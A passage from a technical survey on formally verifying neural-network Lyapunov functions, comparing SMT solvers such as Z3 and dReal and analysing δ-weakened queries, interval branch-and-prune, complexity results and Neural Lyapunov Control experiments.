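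| 500 | timeout | 70.65 | 12.01 | 371.65 | timeout | timeout | timeout |

Among the single-layer networks, only the one with two neurons timed out, on the largest disc. Two neurons are enough to represent x² + 62,500y², which is valid on the disc of radius 500. The timeout therefore cannot be due to a lack of flexibility, which Abate and colleagues suggest may limit small networks on large domains. Extra neurons in the same layer leave V quadratic, so they can only have helped gradient descent find suitable weights. Running time also depends partly on chance, because the initial samples are random. The network with 50 neurons took 31 seconds at radius 200 and only 12 at radius 500.

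The two-layer networks did much worse. From radius 100 upwards, 14 of their 15 runs timed out. They too can represent a valid V, such as (x² + cy²)², but the numbers involved are far larger. Without biases, V contains only terms of degree 4, and by the symmetry in x we can restrict it to x⁴ + bx²y² + dy⁴. Its derivative is

V̇ = 4x⁴(y − 1) + 2bx²y²(y − 2) − 4dy⁴.

At y = 2 the middle term vanishes, leaving 4x⁴ − 64d, so d must exceed x⁴/16. On the disc of radius 100, this bound reaches about 6.2 million, compared with 2500 for a quadratic V. The loss then varies over many orders of magnitude from sample to sample, which probably explains much of the difficulty. Abate and colleagues conclude that one layer suits this system best, though they consider deeper networks promising if training and verification improve.

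### Four systems without a global polynomial Lyapunov function

For a comparison with other methods, Abate and colleagues deliberately chose systems that have no polynomial Lyapunov function on the whole space. A polynomial V can then be valid only on part of the space, so they compared the methods by the largest radius each one reached. The systems are the planar one and three others:

- System 2: ẋ = −x + 2x²y, ẏ = −y.
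- System 3: ẋ = −x, ẏ = −2y + 0.1xy² + z, ż = −z − 1.5y.
- System 4: ẋ = −3x − 0.1xy³, ẏ = −y + z, ż = −z.

They compared their networks with Neural Lyapunov Control, the polynomial templates of Ahmed and colleagues, and SOSTOOLS. Neural Lyapunov Control trains tanh networks and checks them with dReal. SOSTOOLS is a Matlab toolbox that searches numerically for a V that is a sum of squares. It does not verify its results soundly, so they used Z3 to find the radius within which each result holds. All domains cover only states with non-negative coordinates. For Neural Lyapunov Control they also removed a ball of radius 0.1 around the origin, so the guarantee no longer implies convergence to the equilibrium.

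| System | Square network | Neural Lyapunov Control | Templates | SOSTOOLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planar | 500 (12.01 s) | 1 (6.28 s) | 1 (0.22 s) | 800 (6.67 s) |
| 2 | 100 (0.29 s) | 1 (5.45 s) | 1 (0.30 s) | 25 (7.76 s) |
| 3 | 1000 (0.32 s) | 1 (54.12 s) | 1 (2.22 s) | timeout |
| 4 | 1000 (33.27 s) | 1 (37.80 s) | 1 (0.42 s) | timeout |

Neural Lyapunov Control and the templates timed out on anything larger than radius 1. SOSTOOLS beat the networks on the planar system, but its badly scaled coefficients made Z3 time out on the last two systems. For the networks, the split between learner and verifier time varied widely by system. Z3 took 1.28 of the 12.01 seconds on the planar system and 33.11 of the 33.27 seconds on system 4.

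These radii are easy to over-read. System 2 is not even stable on the whole plane. Solving it from (2, 1) gives x = 1/(e^(−t) − ½e^t), which goes to infinity at t ≈ 0.35. Yet V = x² + 10⁸y² satisfies all three Lyapunov conditions on the full disc of radius 100, because

V̇ = −2[(x − x²y)² + (10⁸ − x⁴)y²].

V decreases along the trajectory from (2, 1) until the trajectory leaves the disc, as in the van der Pol example. This V certifies an elliptical region of attraction with a half-height of 0.01. So a score of 100 on this system refers to the set where the inequalities hold, and trajectories from most of that set do not converge.

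System 4 is easy when the coordinates are non-negative, because V = x² + y² + z² is then a Lyapunov function at any radius. Its derivative, −6x² − 0.2x²y³ − 2(y² − yz + z²), is negative at every such state except the origin. The templates include this function, so they failed beyond radius 1 because of the coefficient search or the time limit, not a lack of expressiveness. The comparison is good evidence that the network loop searches well on large domains, but results on four small systems are weak evidence of how it would do on others.

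### What fixed templates achieved

Ahmed and colleagues had used templates in an easier setting, where many of the systems do have a global polynomial Lyapunov function. Their verifier first tries the whole space and moves to a smaller box only if Z3 runs out of time. For a system with six variables it proved

V = 2x₁² + 4x₂⁴ + x₃² + 11x₄² + 2x₅⁴ + 4x₆²

on the whole space, after four rounds and 18 seconds. SOSTOOLS found no V of degree 2 or 4 for this system.

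They compared Z3 with the optimiser Gurobi as the learner, keeping Z3 as the verifier. On random linear systems with three variables, each took about half a second. With ten variables, Gurobi did slightly better than the Z3 figures given earlier, averaging 41 seconds with 5 timeouts in 100 runs. The averages exclude timeouts. Ten variables would be infeasible if the running time reached the worst-case bound, so quadratic forms are evidently much easier than the bound suggests.

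Z3 can also treat unknown constants of the system as extra variables. For ẋ = y, ẏ = −(2 + μ)x − y, the loop found V = (μ + 2)x² + y² in 0.14 seconds, with one proof covering every μ between −2 and 5. Because V̇ = −2y² is zero on the whole x-axis, the proof establishes that trajectories stay bounded, but convergence needs a further argument. Z3 can handle ratios of polynomials too. If V̇ contains an always-positive denominator such as x₃² + 1, multiplying by it preserves the sign of V̇ and makes the query polynomial.

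### Exact solvers since 2020

Other solvers now compete closely with Z3 on polynomial queries. SMT-COMP, the annual solver competition, tests solvers on polynomial formulas without quantifiers in its *QF_NRA (Single Query Track)* (2024). Z3-alpha, which is built on Z3, solved the most problems, 2,813 of 3,104, with a limit of 20 minutes each. cvc5 came second with 2,788 but led on "unsat" problems, solving 1,428 of 1,466. With a limit of 24 seconds, close to the one Abate and colleagues used, Yices2 led overall and on "unsat" problems, where it solved 1,277 to Z3-alpha's 1,152. No solver gave a wrong answer, which matters most for "unsat" because a wrong "unsat" would be a false proof.

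Wrong counterexamples do occur, but they are less serious because one can substitute the state into V and V̇ and check whether it violates a Lyapunov condition. In SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the QF_NRA logic in the Model Validation Track* (2025), where solvers must supply the satisfying values, Yices2 solved 2,105 of 2,777 problems but also made 435 errors. SMT-RAT won with 2,090 solved and no errors.

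Much of the recent research aims to reduce the computation needed to construct cells. Promies and colleagues replace a cell boundary of high degree with a straight one slightly closer to the test point. In the example above, a boundary such as y = 3.9 could replace a complicated curve. Resultants with a linear polynomial are easy to compute, but each conflict then excludes less, so the solver needs more conflicts. They found that the replacement can help overall, given suitable rules for when to make it. Cylindrical algebraic coverings, the method of *Deciding the Consistency of Non-Linear Real Arithmetic Constraints* (2020), instead collect excluded intervals until they cover the whole line. NLSAT performed better overall in that paper's tests, but the coverings method did better on a substantial number of problems.

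*A Hybrid SMT-NRA Solver* (2025) describes a prototype that combines three methods and solved 2,242 of 2,260 problems. A local search found solutions for 1,653 of them, a conflict-driven search settled 581, and only eight needed a full decomposition. The prototype is generally slower than established solvers and accepts only strict inequalities. To use it for a Lyapunov query, one can replace the condition V̇ ≥ 0 with V̇ > −η‖x‖² for a small η > 0, and an "unsat" answer then proves slightly more than necessary.

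*A Variant of Non-uniform Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition for Real Quantifier Elimination* (2025) reports an implementation that beat Z3, cvc5 and Yices2 on a small set of quantified formulas. The implementation was not competitive on formulas without quantifiers, the kind a falsification query produces.

### Where exact checking stops

All of this requires the query to be polynomial. Ahmed and colleagues say the only limitation of their approach is that Z3 cannot fully handle non-polynomial terms, but this excludes tanh networks and any pendulum, whose equations contain a sine.

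The obstacle is partly theoretical. Gallego-Hernández, Lipparini and Mansutti (2026), in *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics*, recall that adding the sine function makes the problem undecidable even with one variable. The equation sin(x) = 0 forces x to be a multiple of π, which lets formulas encode questions about whole numbers that no algorithm can answer in general. With the exponential function, and therefore with tanh(x) = (e^(2x) − 1)/(e^(2x) + 1), a decision procedure exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. The argument about sine does not apply to most Lyapunov queries, because a bounded domain contains only finitely many multiples of π, but practical solvers still have no complete method for queries with these functions.

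An obvious workaround is to replace tanh with a polynomial and give the result to Z3. Consider ẋ = x − 2 tanh(x) with V = x². The Taylor polynomial of degree 5 for tanh is x − x³/3 + 2x⁵/15, and substituting it gives

V̇ = −2x²(1 − 2x²/3 + 4x⁴/15).

The bracket is positive for every x, so Z3 would correctly report "unsat" on the whole line, but this proof covers only the polynomial system. The real system, with tanh, has another equilibrium at x ≈ 1.915, and every trajectory that starts beyond it moves away from the origin. At x = 3 the true V̇ is about +6.

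The substitution works if it has an error bound. For x ≥ 0, tanh(x) lies between x − x³/3 and x, and for x ≤ 0 the two bounds swap. A new variable h replaces tanh(x) in the query, constrained only to lie between these bounds. The query is polynomial again, and an "unsat" result holds for every function within the bounds, including tanh. In the worst case V̇ = 2x²(−1 + 2x²/3), which is negative for 0 < |x| ≤ 1.2, so the proof holds on that range. A bound of fixed size, such as |h − x| ≤ 0.01, would fail near the origin, where V̇ shrinks to zero.

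Gallego-Hernández and colleagues automate this idea. Their solver first treats each value of sine or exp as an unconstrained variable. When the polynomial procedure returns values that do not match the true function, the solver adds a polynomial bound that rules them out and continues. They built it into Yices2, and on 2,512 problems it outperformed MathSAT, cvc5 and dReal on both "sat" and "unsat" instances. It remains incomplete, and in one of its modes it accepts values that match only to within a tolerance δ, a compromise used much earlier in dReal.

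## A tanh neuron given to dReal

dReal accepts tanh, sine and exponentials, at the price of one inexact answer. Its "unsat" is a proof, like Z3's. In place of "sat" it returns "δ-sat", and the state that comes with this answer may be a real violation of the Lyapunov conditions or only a near miss. A single tanh neuron is enough to see where both answers come from. Take the system ẋ = −x and let V be the neuron's output squared:

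V = tanh²(x), V̇ = −2x · tanh(x) · (1 − tanh²(x)).

For x ≠ 0, x and tanh(x) have the same sign and 1 − tanh²(x) is positive, so V̇ < 0. V is therefore a valid Lyapunov function on the whole line, including the domain [−1, 1]. dReal computes bounds on V̇ over pieces of the domain instead of using this sign argument.

### Bounding V̇ on an interval

Suppose x lies in [0.5, 1]. Since tanh is increasing, tanh(x) lies between 0.462 and 0.762, and 1 − tanh²(x) lies between 0.419 and 0.787. The product of x and these two factors is at least 0.5 × 0.462 × 0.419, or about 0.097. V̇ is −2 times this product, so V̇ ≤ −0.19 for every x in the interval. In the falsification query, the solver searches for a state with V̇ ≥ 0, so it can discard the whole interval after one evaluation.

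On [0, 0.1] the same calculation is inconclusive. Both x and tanh(x) can be zero there, so the computed range of V̇ runs from −0.02 to 0. The query allows the value 0, so the solver has to split the interval. On [0.05, 0.1] the upper bound is about −0.0049, so the solver can discard that half. On [0, 0.05] the upper bound is zero again.

The solver does all this in floating-point arithmetic, but it rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, require only that the computed interval contain every value the function takes on the box. Rounding can make the interval wider and the search longer, but it cannot produce a false proof.

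### Branch and prune

Interval constraint propagation turns this calculation into a search. A box is a set of states in which each variable ranges over an interval, so with one variable a box is just an interval. The algorithm keeps a list of boxes, which at first contains only the domain, and repeats the following steps:

1. Take a box from the list.
2. Prune it: use the constraints to cut away parts that cannot contain a solution. If nothing remains, go on to the next box.
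3. If the remaining box is at least ε wide in some variable, split it and put both halves on the list.
4. Otherwise stop and return "δ-sat" with this box.

If the list runs empty, the answer is "unsat".

V̇ has the same value at x and −x, so we only need to follow the search on [0, 1]. The table gives the first steps of the search, with the ends of each range rounded outwards.

| Box | Computed range of V̇ | Next step |
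|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | −1.53 to 0 | split |
| [0.5, 1] | −1.20 to −0.19 | discard |
| [0, 0.5] | −0.47 to 0 | split |
| [0.25, 0.5] | −0.44 to −0.096 | discard |
| [0, 0.25] | −0.13 to 0 | split |
| [0.125, 0.25] | −0.13 to −0.029 | discard |

After each split, the algorithm discards the right half and keeps the left half, which still touches the origin. With ε = 0.001, the tenth split leaves a box about 0.00098 wide, and the algorithm stops with "δ-sat".

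Pruning can also shrink a box without splitting it. For the equation x − y² = 0 with x in [1, 2] and y in [0, 4], Gao and colleagues cut the range of y to [0, 2] in one step, because y² is at least 4 on the rest of the range and x is at most 2. A stronger rule, box-consistent pruning, tests one variable at a time. It keeps only the values for which the constraint can hold while all other variables range over their full intervals. On the tanh example, this rule would contract [0, 1] almost to the origin at once. The rule is less effective with several state variables, because the other intervals are still wide.

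The interval search handles only constraints that must all hold together, but the falsification query also contains two "or" conditions, (V ≤ 0 or V̇ ≥ 0) and (x < 0 or x > 0). A SAT solver picks one alternative from each and passes the chosen constraints to the interval search. dReal returns "δ-sat" as soon as one combination is δ-sat, and "unsat" only after ruling out every combination.

### The relaxed query

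To say precisely what "δ-sat" means, Gao and colleagues first rewrite each constraint as an equation f = 0. The inequality V̇ ≥ 0 becomes V̇ − v = 0, where v is a new variable that ranges from 0 to some number larger than V̇ can reach. The δ-weakening of the query replaces every equation f = 0 by |f| ≤ δ, for a positive number δ that the user chooses. A suitable v then exists exactly when V̇ ≥ −δ. The bounded δ-SMT problem asks for one of two answers:

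- "unsat": the original query has no solution.
- "δ-sat": the weakened query has a solution.

Every solution of the original query also solves the weakened one, so at least one of the answers is always correct. Both are correct when only the weakened query has a solution, and the definition then lets the solver return either.

In the tanh example with δ = 0.01, the weakened inequality is V̇ ≥ −0.01. Near the origin V̇ is about −2x², so every x within about 0.071 of the origin satisfies it. Only the origin satisfies the original V̇ ≥ 0, so the other states are spurious counterexamples. The other half of the query, V ≤ 0, similarly becomes V ≤ 0.01, which holds within about 0.100 of the origin.

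The affected region shrinks slowly as δ decreases. V̇ is nearly quadratic there, so the region's radius is about √(δ/2), which is 0.007 for a δ of 0.0001. Multiplying V by 100 has the same effect as dividing δ by 100, but doesn't change whether V is a Lyapunov function. A given δ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the network's output.

The problem remains for every positive δ as long as the domain contains the origin. V̇ is continuous and equals zero at the equilibrium for every candidate V, so some nearby states always have V̇ ≥ −δ. Excluding only the point x = 0 does not help, because the weakening also relaxes the constraint x > 0, and the solver works with closed boxes, which include their end points. The origin therefore remains a solution, and branch and prune returns "δ-sat" for every candidate V, valid or not. The simplest fix is to exclude a small ball around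 the origin from the query, but this leaves the states inside the ball unproved.

With such a gap, the answers become informative. For the V̇ half of the query on 0.1 ≤ |x| ≤ 1, V̇ is at most −0.0197, so the weakened inequality has no solution for δ = 0.01, and only "unsat" is correct. On 0.05 ≤ |x| ≤ 1, both answers are correct, because V̇ is about −0.005 at x = 0.05, which satisfies the weakened inequality.

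Tanh networks can also produce near misses far from the equilibrium. For large inputs tanh is almost flat, so V hardly changes as the state moves. On the larger domain [−5, 5], V̇ rises back above −0.01 once |x| exceeds about 4.04, and at |x| = 5 it is only about −0.0018. Excluding a ball around the origin doesn't remove these near misses, but using a smaller δ such as 0.001 does, and so does rewriting the query. The factor 1 − tanh²(x) is always positive, so V̇ ≥ 0 is equivalent to x · tanh(x) ≤ 0. The weakened form, x · tanh(x) ≤ 0.01, fails wherever |x| exceeds about 0.1, so the only near misses left are close to the origin.

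### What to do with a returned state

A state from a "δ-sat" answer is easy to test by substituting it into V̇. If the solver returns x = 0.0005, V̇ ≈ −5 × 10⁻⁷, which is negative, so the counterexample is spurious. Adding this state to the training data in a CEGIS loop achieves nothing because the condition already holds there, and the next query is likely to return almost the same state.

A spurious state does not rule out real violations elsewhere in the domain, because the solver stops at the first box it cannot eliminate. The system ẋ = x − 2 tanh(x) with V = x², for which the Taylor polynomial gave a misleading proof, has a large violation at x = 3. On [0, 3], a search that always examines the left half first narrows to the origin and returns "δ-sat" there, without evaluating any box that contains 3 but not 0. A user who dismissed this answer as spurious and accepted V would be accepting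 a false certificate.

Gao and colleagues argue that "δ-sat" is useful even when no exact violation exists. In their example of safety checking, a system that a tiny perturbation makes unsafe can hardly count as safe in practice. This argument works well for states away from the equilibrium, where a V̇ just below zero does mean a thin margin. It is less convincing at the equilibrium, where every Lyapunov function has V̇ = 0, however robust the system is. It still partly applies there, because a small constant disturbance shifts the point where the system settles, as with the controller u = −y + e. The system then converges to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium rather than to the exact point.

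### Three conditions on pruning

A pruning rule can be as clever as its designer likes, but Gao and colleagues show that three conditions are both sufficient and necessary for δ-completeness, meaning that the algorithm always ends with a correct answer to the δ-SMT problem:

- The pruned box lies inside the original one.
- If the pruned box is not empty, zero lies in the computed range of f on it.
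- Pruning never removes a true solution of f = 0.

For each condition, the paper describes a pruning rule that fails because it violates that condition. Without the first condition, pruning could enlarge boxes and undo every split, so the search would never end. Without the second, pruning could shrink the box for x² + 1 = 0 on [−1, 1] to the single point 1, and the solver would falsely report "δ-sat", although x² + 1 equals 2 there. Without the third, pruning could empty every box, and the solver would report "unsat" for every query.

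The third condition matters most for a Lyapunov proof because only that condition makes "unsat" trustworthy. An implementation that violated only the other two would waste the user's time, but it would never certify a wrong V.

The precision ε also depends on δ. Gao and colleagues choose ε small enough that f changes by less than δ across any box of width ε. If the computed range of f is wider than the true range, ε must be smaller still, so that the computed range is also narrower than δ. Every state in a final box whose computed range contains zero then satisfies |f| < δ.

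### Why a fine grid is enough

An algorithm can solve the relaxed problem even though the exact problem with sine is undecidable. The proof by Gao and colleagues evaluates the functions at the points of a fine grid and does not need boxes. The numbers for the tanh example illustrate how it works.

On [−1, 1] the slope of V̇ never exceeds 1.05 in size. With grid points 0.004 apart, every state is within 0.002 of one of them, and V̇ differs between the two by less than δ/4 = 0.0025. The algorithm computes V̇ at each of the 501 grid points with an error below δ/8 = 0.00125. Two cases can then occur:

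- At some grid point the computed value is above −δ/2 = −0.005. The true value is then above −0.00625, so this point satisfies V̇ ≥ −0.01, and the answer is "δ-sat".
- At every grid point the computed value is −0.005 or lower. The true values there are below −0.00375, and V̇ at any state in between is below −0.00375 + 0.0025 = −0.00125. No state has V̇ ≥ 0, and the answer is "unsat".

The origin is a grid point, so the first case applies. If the domain were 0.1 ≤ |x| ≤ 1, the second case would apply.

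The argument needs only a way to compute each function to any desired accuracy and a bound on how fast the function can change. Polynomials, exp, sin, tanh and their compositions all meet both requirements on a bounded domain. The tolerance δ is essential because, without it, no finite accuracy could determine whether a computed value very close to zero has a true value of exactly zero.

The grid would be impractical in higher dimensions, since the same spacing in six variables gives 501⁶ points, more than 10¹⁶. Branch and prune improves on it by discarding large boxes wherever V̇ is far from zero.

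### Variables that occur more than once

Interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as if it could vary independently. For example, x − x is 0 for every x in [0, 1], but interval arithmetic computes [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1].

The variable x occurs three times in V̇. On [0.5, 1] the computed range was −1.20 to −0.19, while the true range is about −0.64 to −0.36. The bound of −0.19 comes from setting x = 0.5 in the first two factors and x = 1 in the third. The error is larger on [−1, 1], where the calculation combines x = −1 with tanh(x) = 0.76, although x and tanh(x) always have the same sign. This gives an upper bound of +1.52 for a function that is never positive.

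Splitting the box gradually reduces this excess. On [0.5, 0.75] and [0.75, 1], the upper bounds are about −0.28 and −0.40, which are closer to the true maxima. The excess shrinks roughly in proportion to the width of the boxes, so the method still works with repeated variables but needs more boxes.

How a formula is written therefore affects the running time. For the planar system, V = x² + y² gives

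V̇ = −2x² + 2x²y − 2y² = 2x²(y − 1) − 2y².

On the box with x in [1, 2] and y in [0.5, 0.9], the true maximum is −1.5. The expanded form gives an upper bound of −2 + 7.2 − 0.5 = 4.7, so the solver has to split the box. The factored form gives −0.2 − 0.5 = −0.7, so the solver can discard the box.

Interval arithmetic handles unrolled networks poorly. Each first-layer neuron receives a weighted sum of all state variables, so with ten such neurons every variable appears ten times in V. V̇ multiplies the slopes of the same neurons by the vector field, which adds more occurrences. Large positive and negative contributions from different neurons may cancel at every state, but interval arithmetic misses most of this cancellation on a wide box.

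### The cost of dimension

If the solver needs boxes of width 0.1 to cover [−1, 1]ⁿ, it needs 20ⁿ of them, which is 400 in two dimensions and 64 million in six. In ten dimensions it needs about 10¹³, which would take almost four months at a million boxes per second.

The solver rarely needs boxes of the same width everywhere. In the one-dimensional search above, the first split eliminated half the interval, and the boxes became small only near the origin. The number of boxes depends on how close V̇ comes to zero and on how much the computed ranges exceed the true ones. A network V that meets the conditions by a wide margin can take much less computation to check than one of the same size that barely meets them. But a larger margin only changes the width of the boxes, and for any fixed width below that of the domain, their number still grows exponentially with n.

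### A polynomial network in dReal

With square activations in place of tanh, dReal runs the same algorithm, since it can also compute bounds for polynomials. The theorems of Gao and colleagues apply unchanged. dReal does not switch to the exact methods that Z3 uses, so it can still return "δ-sat" for a query on which Z3 would return "unsat".

For example, V = x² + 2500y² is a valid Lyapunov function for the planar system on the disc of radius 100. With δ = 0.01, the weakened query has solutions up to about 0.071 from the origin along the x-axis and 0.0014 along the y-axis. dReal returns "δ-sat" unless the query excludes the neighbourhood of the origin.

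The edge of the disc causes a separate difficulty. At y = 2 and x² = 9996,

V̇ = 2x²(y − 1) − 5000y² = 19,992 − 20,000 = −8.

Two terms of about 20,000 nearly cancel, and the interval calculation must bound each of them to within 8. The disc is 200 units across, but even with x known exactly, dReal can discard a box there only if it is less than 0.0004 tall. With c = 5000 instead of 2500, V̇ is about −20,000 at the same state, and dReal can discard boxes half a unit tall. Cylindrical algebraic decomposition can handle the narrow margin without particular difficulty because it compares the roots exactly, however close together they are.

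An exact solver can also settle cases where a function touches zero without crossing it. For example, Z3 can prove that (x − y)² < 0 has no solution, whereas dReal's weakened version holds on the entire diagonal x = y for any δ. But dReal avoids eliminating variables, the step that makes Z3's worst case doubly exponential, and a high degree affects it only by widening the intervals. For polynomial networks, Z3 therefore suits queries with few variables or thin margins, while dReal may cope with a complicated polynomial if V̇ stays well below zero.

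### Complexity of the relaxed problem

Gao and colleagues also prove that the bounded δ-SMT problem with polynomials, exp and sin is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can confirm any "yes" answer in polynomial time when given a suitable hint. The hint here is one point of the fine grid. The grid may have exponentially many points, but each takes only a modest number of digits to write down, and a computer can evaluate the constraints there quickly. This argument gives no such short hint for an "unsat" answer, which depends on all the points.

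NP-complete also means that every other problem in NP translates into this one. Gao and colleagues prove this by translating formulas with true-or-false variables into constraints on real numbers, where 0 and 1 stand for the two truth values. The two values stay distinct as long as δ is below 0.5.

The result assumes a fixed range for the variables and limits how deeply the functions may be nested. The nesting limit matters for networks because every layer adds a level, and the computation needed to evaluate nested functions to a given accuracy can grow exponentially with depth.

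NP-completeness alone does not imply that exponential time is necessary. Many researchers had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that even formulas with true-or-false variables require exponential time in the worst case. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, reports that OpenAI's models proved this hypothesis false. The proof does not speed up dReal, whose box search can still take exponentially many steps.

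If the constraints may also contain solutions of differential equations, as a query about trajectories would require, the relaxed problem can be as hard as any problem in PSPACE. This class includes NP and consists of the problems solvable with polynomial memory, with no limit on time. The Lyapunov conditions need only V and the vector field, so they stay within the NP-complete case.

### Exact answers for tanh networks

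Unlike the undecidable problem, the relaxed one bounds the variables and tolerates an error of δ. For sine, bounding the variables is enough to block the usual undecidability argument. It helps much less with the exponential function. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, recall a theorem about formulas built from polynomials and the function exp(1/(1 + x²)), which applies exp only to numbers between 0 and 1. An algorithm that decided all such formulas would yield one for the unrestricted exponential function.

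Tarski's exponential function problem is whether such an algorithm exists. Tarski posed it together with his method for polynomials. Isac and colleagues show that it is equivalent to exact verification of neural networks that may combine sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and NLReLU, a less common activation equal to ln(1 + x) for positive x and zero otherwise. One direction of the equivalence is simple because sigmoid and tanh are ratios of exponentials. A network query therefore becomes a formula with exp, which a solution to Tarski's problem would decide.

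The other direction has to express multiplication and exp through a network, whose layers only add, scale and apply activations. Isac and colleagues first build a logarithm. For x between 0 and 1,

σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln(x),

where σ is the sigmoid, because the terms ln(1 − x) and ln(1 + x) cancel. Logarithms then turn addition into multiplication, since ln(a) + ln(b) = ln(ab). This step depends on NLReLU, and Isac and colleagues leave open whether the equivalence holds without it. For networks with only sigmoid and tanh, their theorem therefore shows that a solution to Tarski's problem would be enough, but not that it is necessary.

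Lyapunov queries go beyond the queries in that theorem, because V̇ multiplies the neurons' slopes by the vector field. With multiplication, tanh alone is enough to define the exponential, because y(1 − tanh(x)) = 1 + tanh(x) holds exactly when y = e^(2x). An exact solver that decided every formula made of polynomials and tanh would therefore solve Tarski's problem without NLReLU. Particular formulas can still be easy, as the sign argument for tanh² shows. Isac and colleagues also cite a proof that verification is decidable for sigmoidal networks with one hidden layer. That could help with the condition on V, but V̇ is not the output of such a network.

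Tarski's problem still appears to be open in late 2026. Berarducci and Gallinaro's *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, dated 24 June 2026, gives a new proof that the theory is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds. Roughly, the conjecture states that numbers and their exponentials satisfy only the polynomial equations that the laws of exponents force on them. This helps because a computer can show that an expression with exponentials is nonzero by calculating enough digits, but calculating digits cannot show that it is exactly zero. Berarducci and Gallinaro also recall that decidability is equivalent to a weaker form of the conjecture, so solving Tarski's problem would also settle that weaker form.

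In September, *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) still described decidability as a conjecture. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) is a selection of AI-generated results as of 7 October. Its logic entries include Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers but not Tarski's problem. Because the collection is only a selection, this omission is weak evidence that no proof exists. Even a proof of decidability might change little in practice at first, as happened with Tarski's method for polynomials.

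## Neural Lyapunov Control: tanh networks for a pendulum and a ducted fan

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) trains the controller and V together in a CEGIS loop, with dReal as the verifier. The learner can therefore make V̇ negative by changing either or both.

The candidate is V = tanh(W₂ tanh(W₁x + b₁) + b₂), with four or six neurons in the hidden layer. Chang and colleagues rule out ReLU networks because the query contains the gradient of V, and a ReLU network has no gradient at its kinks. The controller is a linear function of the state with no bias term, so it outputs zero at the origin.

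### The Lyapunov risk

The training loss, which Chang and colleagues call the Lyapunov risk, adds up the violations at N sampled states:

L = (1/N) Σ [max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, V̇(xᵢ))] + V(0)².

Every true Lyapunov function has zero risk, but so does V = 0, which does not prove stability. Samples that meet the conditions do not affect the risk, unlike in the leaky loss of Abate and colleagues. dReal must therefore rule out useless minimisers such as V = 0, for which every state in the query's domain is a counterexample.

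Gradient descent adjusts the weights of V and of the controller at the same time. It rarely finds a good controller from a random start, so Chang and colleagues initialise the controller with a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). The weights of V can start at random. LQR, a standard method, replaces f with its linear approximation at the equilibrium (for a pendulum, sin θ becomes θ) and computes the linear controller that minimises a quadratic function of the state and control effort, accumulated over time. Its stability guarantee holds only near the equilibrium, where the approximation is accurate. *Augmented Neural Lyapunov Control* (Grande, Peruffo and colleagues, 2023) later removed the need for the LQR start.

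A further loss term is meant to enlarge the region of attraction:

(1/N) Σ (‖xᵢ‖ − αV(xᵢ)), with a tunable α.

Chang and colleagues want this term to control how quickly V grows with distance from the origin. As printed, it only rewards larger values of V, because ‖xᵢ‖ does not depend on the weights. Squaring the difference would have the intended effect by pulling V towards ‖x‖/α, whose level sets are round. A round sublevel set can grow until it fills a round domain, but a long, thin one has to stop when its tips reach the edge.

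### The query and its excluded ball

dReal receives the falsification query

x₁² + … + xₙ² ≥ ε, and (V ≤ 0 or V̇ ≥ 0),

with x restricted to the domain. The first condition excludes a ball around the origin, without which dReal would return "δ-sat" for every candidate. Because ε bounds the squared distance, the ball has radius √ε.

Chang and colleagues choose δ far below ε to reduce spurious counterexamples. At the edge of the ball, V̇ is typically about −qε for some q > 0 that depends on the scale of V, so this choice works if δ is also well below qε.

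The experiments use ε = 0.25 and δ = 0.01, followed by a second check with a smaller ε. The second check is essential for the two-link robot because its domain and the ball excluded at ε = 0.25 both have radius 0.5, so the first query covers only the domain's boundary. The second check uses ε = 0.01, which equals the δ reported for this system, so δ is no longer far below ε.

### Four systems

The vehicle in the table follows a circular path, and its state is a distance error and an angle error. The Caltech ducted fan is a small aircraft in hover, described by its position, its orientation and their rates of change. The two-link robot balances upright on two joints.

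| System | State variables | Learning (s) | Falsification (s) | Samples | Iterations | Final ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 25.5 | 0.6 | 500 | 430 | 0.04 |
| Path following | 2 | 36.3 | 0.2 | 500 | 610 | 0.01 |
| Ducted fan | 6 | 1455.16 | 50.84 | 1000 | 3000 | 0.01 |
| Two-link balancing | 4 | 6000 | 458.27 | 1000 | 4000 | 0.01 |

Training took most of the time in every case, and dReal's share never exceeded about 7%. The two-link robot took longer than the fan despite having fewer state variables, so dimension alone does not determine the running time.

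### What remains open inside the ball

The loss only encourages the condition V(0) = 0, and the query does not check it, but readers can test it using the trained weights listed in the *Neural Lyapunov Control Appendix*. Substituting the origin gives V(0) ≈ 0.21 for the pendulum, 0.27 for path following, 0.007 for the fan and 0.70 for the two-link robot, so none of the four networks is a Lyapunov function in the strict sense.

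Part of this problem is easy to fix. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) replaces V with V(x) − V(0), which is zero at the origin by construction and has the same V̇. But for the pendulum, the gradient of V at the origin is not quite zero, and the lowest point of V lies a few hundredths away. As a result, V̇ is positive at some states close to the origin, and subtracting V(0) does not change that.

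The proof outside the ball still shows that any trajectory starting in a sublevel set inside the domain reaches the ball in finite time. While the trajectory is outside the ball, V decreases at no less than some fixed rate, which cannot continue forever on a bounded set. The argument does not require V to be positive. Wu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for discrete-time systems.

Once inside, the trajectory may leave the ball again, but V can never rise above its maximum on the ball, so how far the trajectory can go depends on the shape of V. For the pendulum, the ball has radius 0.2, or about 11 degrees in angle. V is about 0.226 at angle 0.2 and zero velocity, on the edge of the ball, but only about 0.225 at angle zero and angular velocity 1.6. So the proof alone does not rule out the pendulum continuing to swing through the upright position at 1.6 radians per second, eight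 times the ball's radius. Chang and colleagues describe disturbances inside the ball as physically insignificant, which is less accurate for a ball this large than for a tiny one.

### The relaxed conditions

For the ducted fan and the linked robots, Chang and colleagues slightly relaxed the Lyapunov conditions after training converged, to avoid numerical problems in dReal. They do not say in the paper how much they relaxed the conditions, and they refer readers to the project's website for the effect.

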